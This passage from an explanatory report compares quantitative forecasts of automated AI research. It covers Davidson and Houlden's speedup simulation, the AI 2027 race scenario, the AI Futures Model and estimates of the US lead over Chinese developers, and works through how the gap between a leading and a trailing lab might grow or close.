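| Doublings of research speed per doubling of AI labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup is far below 900 because research also needs experiments and parallel researchers get in each other's way. Most of the methods that Davidson and Houlden tried gave speedups between 10 and 28, though one of these was a survey of only five researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will probably have already found the easiest improvements.

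Their median r starts from the image recognition estimate of 1.4. Adjustments much like Eth and Davidson's raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.7. A final adjustment lowers it to 1.2 because progress up to 2030 will leave less to discover.

The distance to the ceiling is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI to automate research will need 100 to a million times as much training computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then guess how far software could improve on the brain, which is limited by the length of a human life and the size of the skull.

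In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. With the median inputs, growth accelerates for only about 15 doublings, and the growth rate peaks at a third above its initial value. The chances of very fast progress across all the runs are as follows.

| Progress at the recent pace | Achieved within one year | Achieved within four months |
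|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

"Progress" here includes the gains from growing compute in recent AI development, although the simulated lab has to match them with software alone. Allowing time to retrain models hardly changes the results. If AI's help builds up over five years instead of arriving at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent, though that version also uses more optimistic values for r and the ceiling.

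Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to one significant figure at most. It leaves out growth in compute, radically new kinds of AI, and pauses for safety checks or legal review.

### Two labs on the same path

A simulation can use the leader's path, delayed by a few months, as the follower's path, as in Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff duration. The gap between the labs is then the progress the leader made during the lag.

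So the percentages above are already a forecast for two labs. If the follower is four months behind, there is a 41 percent chance that at some point it will be at least three years of ordinary progress behind, and a 12 percent chance that it will be ten years behind. If the follower is one year behind, the chances are 57 and 18 percent.

The next table shows the gap, in doublings of the software level, between two labs that are three months apart, using the median inputs and then a lower r. In Davidson and Houlden's units, software recently doubled every three months, and eight doublings equal a year of overall progress.

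| Months after the leader automates | Gap with r = 1.2 | Gap with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The gap widens mostly in the first three months, when only the leader has automated its research. Working eight times as fast as before, the leader would make eight doublings in those months even if its progress never accelerated further. The widest gap therefore depends more on the initial speedup and the length of the lag than on r, unless r is well above 1. At r = 2.4, for example, the leader is 18 doublings ahead after three months. The gap later closes because progress slows at both labs.

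The sudden start exaggerates this jump. If weaker AI had already made research four times as fast at both labs, the gap would begin at four doublings instead of one.

Shifting the path also assumes that the labs have the same fixed amount of compute, the same ceiling and the same luck, and that neither learns from the other. If compute kept growing equally at both labs, the lag would shrink.

### The race in *AI 2027*

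The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a quantitative scenario about a race between AI companies. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads, and the others are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 the main Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

The story gives OpenBrain these research speedups, which apply to algorithms and not to the growth of compute:

| Date in the story | Speedup | OpenBrain's AI |
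|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Helps with coding |
| January 2027 | 3 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Codes better than any human |
| June 2027 | 10 | Does most of the research with little human help |

OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months, so its rivals can't use them for research. But Chinese spies regularly pass on its algorithms, and in February 2027 they steal the model behind the threefold speedup. In July the trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January.

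The compute figures come from a separate forecast, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which projects that the two or three largest AI developers will each have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. China as a whole has about 12 percent, and the government gradually concentrates it in one project. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives that project 10 percent of the world total, so the American leader has 1.5 to 2 times as much.

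China's assumed share of computing power may be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen.

*AI 2027* assumes the size of the lag between its trailing developer, DeepCent, and the leader. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold. These sources could make the story more plausible, but no equation relates the lag to DeepCent's compute or the methods it stole.

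If a rival stayed six months behind OpenBrain, the speedups imply that the gap in algorithms would roughly triple within a year, from nine months of unaided progress to 28. In the first half of 2026, OpenBrain works at 1.5 times the unaided speed, which gives the nine months (6 × 1.5). In the first half of 2027, it works for two months at three times the unaided speed, three months at four times and one month at ten times, which gives the 28.

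So far, AI has improved more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent speed, a rival six months behind would trail by about four months of the scenario's events.

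### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a larger simulation, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. It follows the leading AI project through three stages:

1. AI learns to do all the project's coding. The first version of the model estimated when this would happen from METR's time horizons.
2. AI acquires "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
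3. AI does all the research and improves itself, up to the limits of intelligence.

Unlike Davidson and Houlden's simulation, this one lets compute grow. It also makes research taste central to the feedback loop. Once coding takes little effort, experiments become the bottleneck, so a project gains most by choosing better ones.

The AI Futures Project tested whether taste alone could sustain acceleration by comparing how long successive doublings of the research speedup took after full automation. In the median case, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of the simulations each took less time. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

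To apply these figures to two labs on the same path, suppose the labs are three months apart and the leader's first doubling takes six months. When it ends, the leader's speedup is 1.41 times the follower's. By the end of the third doubling, the ratio is 2.0 if each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and 1.27 if each takes 20 percent longer. The lead in research speed therefore narrows in the median case, unless growing compute or further gains in coding keep progress accelerating.

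Kokotajlo, who contributed to both models, said in December 2025 that he expected events much like those in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later, but did not expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in that scenario.

The model's dates have moved a long way since then. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2030 and Lifland's was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028. The largest change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from that assessment that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that *AI 2027* reaches five months later.

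They then kept only the simulations that matched this figure. In these, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

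The update's authors all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They also think China will probably be able to steal the training methods for a superhuman researcher built that soon, and perhaps the model itself. The simulation doesn't include such theft, which could erase much of a lead just as it became most valuable.

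### A lead of four to eight months

In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would stop the supply of both.

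The post shows no calculation for either number. Together they imply that China, with only existing American work left to copy, would make the remaining progress a third to two thirds as fast as the United States did. Gan turned the same two judgments into a diffusion rate.

The AI Futures Project uses its model to estimate how various restrictions would slow American companies. One would reserve 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they must publish. The analysis accounts for China's response only through an estimated year of breathing space, which could shrink or grow as Chinese research changed. Slowing down would give China less to copy, while racing ahead with poor security could let it obtain new capabilities soon after American companies developed them. The post therefore suggests that slowing down while improving security could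 even increase the American lead at superhuman capability levels.

The next table compares this estimate with the simulations, including the two that follow both sides: Gan's and the one in Sytsma's RAND report.

| Work | Developers tracked | Source of acceleration | Diffusion | Compute | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | One | AI research labor | None | Fixed | Constant if the path is shifted | Widens, then closes (median inputs) |
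| *AI 2027* | One in detail, rivals in outline | Assigned speedups, from 1.5 to 10 by June 2027 | Spying and theft | Leader 15–20% of world total, China about 12% | Assumed: 3–9 months | Not calculated; triples in a year at a constant lag |
| AI Futures Model | The leading project | Coding and research taste | None | Grows | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| *How to pace the US frontier* | Two countries, by judgment | None for the follower | Implied by the slow catch-up | Restricted for the leader | 4–8 months; 12 to catch up | Not calculated |
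| Gan | Two | Better models and more compute | 10.6% of the gap a month | Doubles every 6 months | Falls from 6 months to about 5 | Widens about elevenfold |
| Sytsma | Two blocs | Technology, deployment and income | Part of how fast gaps close | Grows with income | Not calculated | Widens in about 80% of runs |

### Objections to guessed inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with eight and argues that the larger model is too sensitive to time horizons. One parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

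The AI Futures Project had already acknowledged that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It defends the model as a way to make its reasoning explicit, and lets anyone change the inputs on a website. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that different views of the time-horizon trend could produce vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what the model is meant to predict but harder to measure.

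The model still made a large error three months later. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4 percent chance to a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The earlier model had erred in the other direction, partly because it left out diminishing returns to software research.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, objects that the chip production section of Dean's compute forecast almost completely ignores China. Dean does count Chinese chips when dividing up the world's compute, and assumes they are about three years behind Nvidia's. Defenders of the forecast replied that Huawei's new system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much. At those rates, American companies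 would add eight to ten times as much compute.

The progress gap between two developers is the follower's lag multiplied by the leader's speed, so uncertainty about one multiplies uncertainty about the other. If the follower is four to eight months behind and the leader is progressing at 1.3 to 3 times its earlier pace, the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic, the gap equals 5 to 24 months of progress at the leader's earlier pace.
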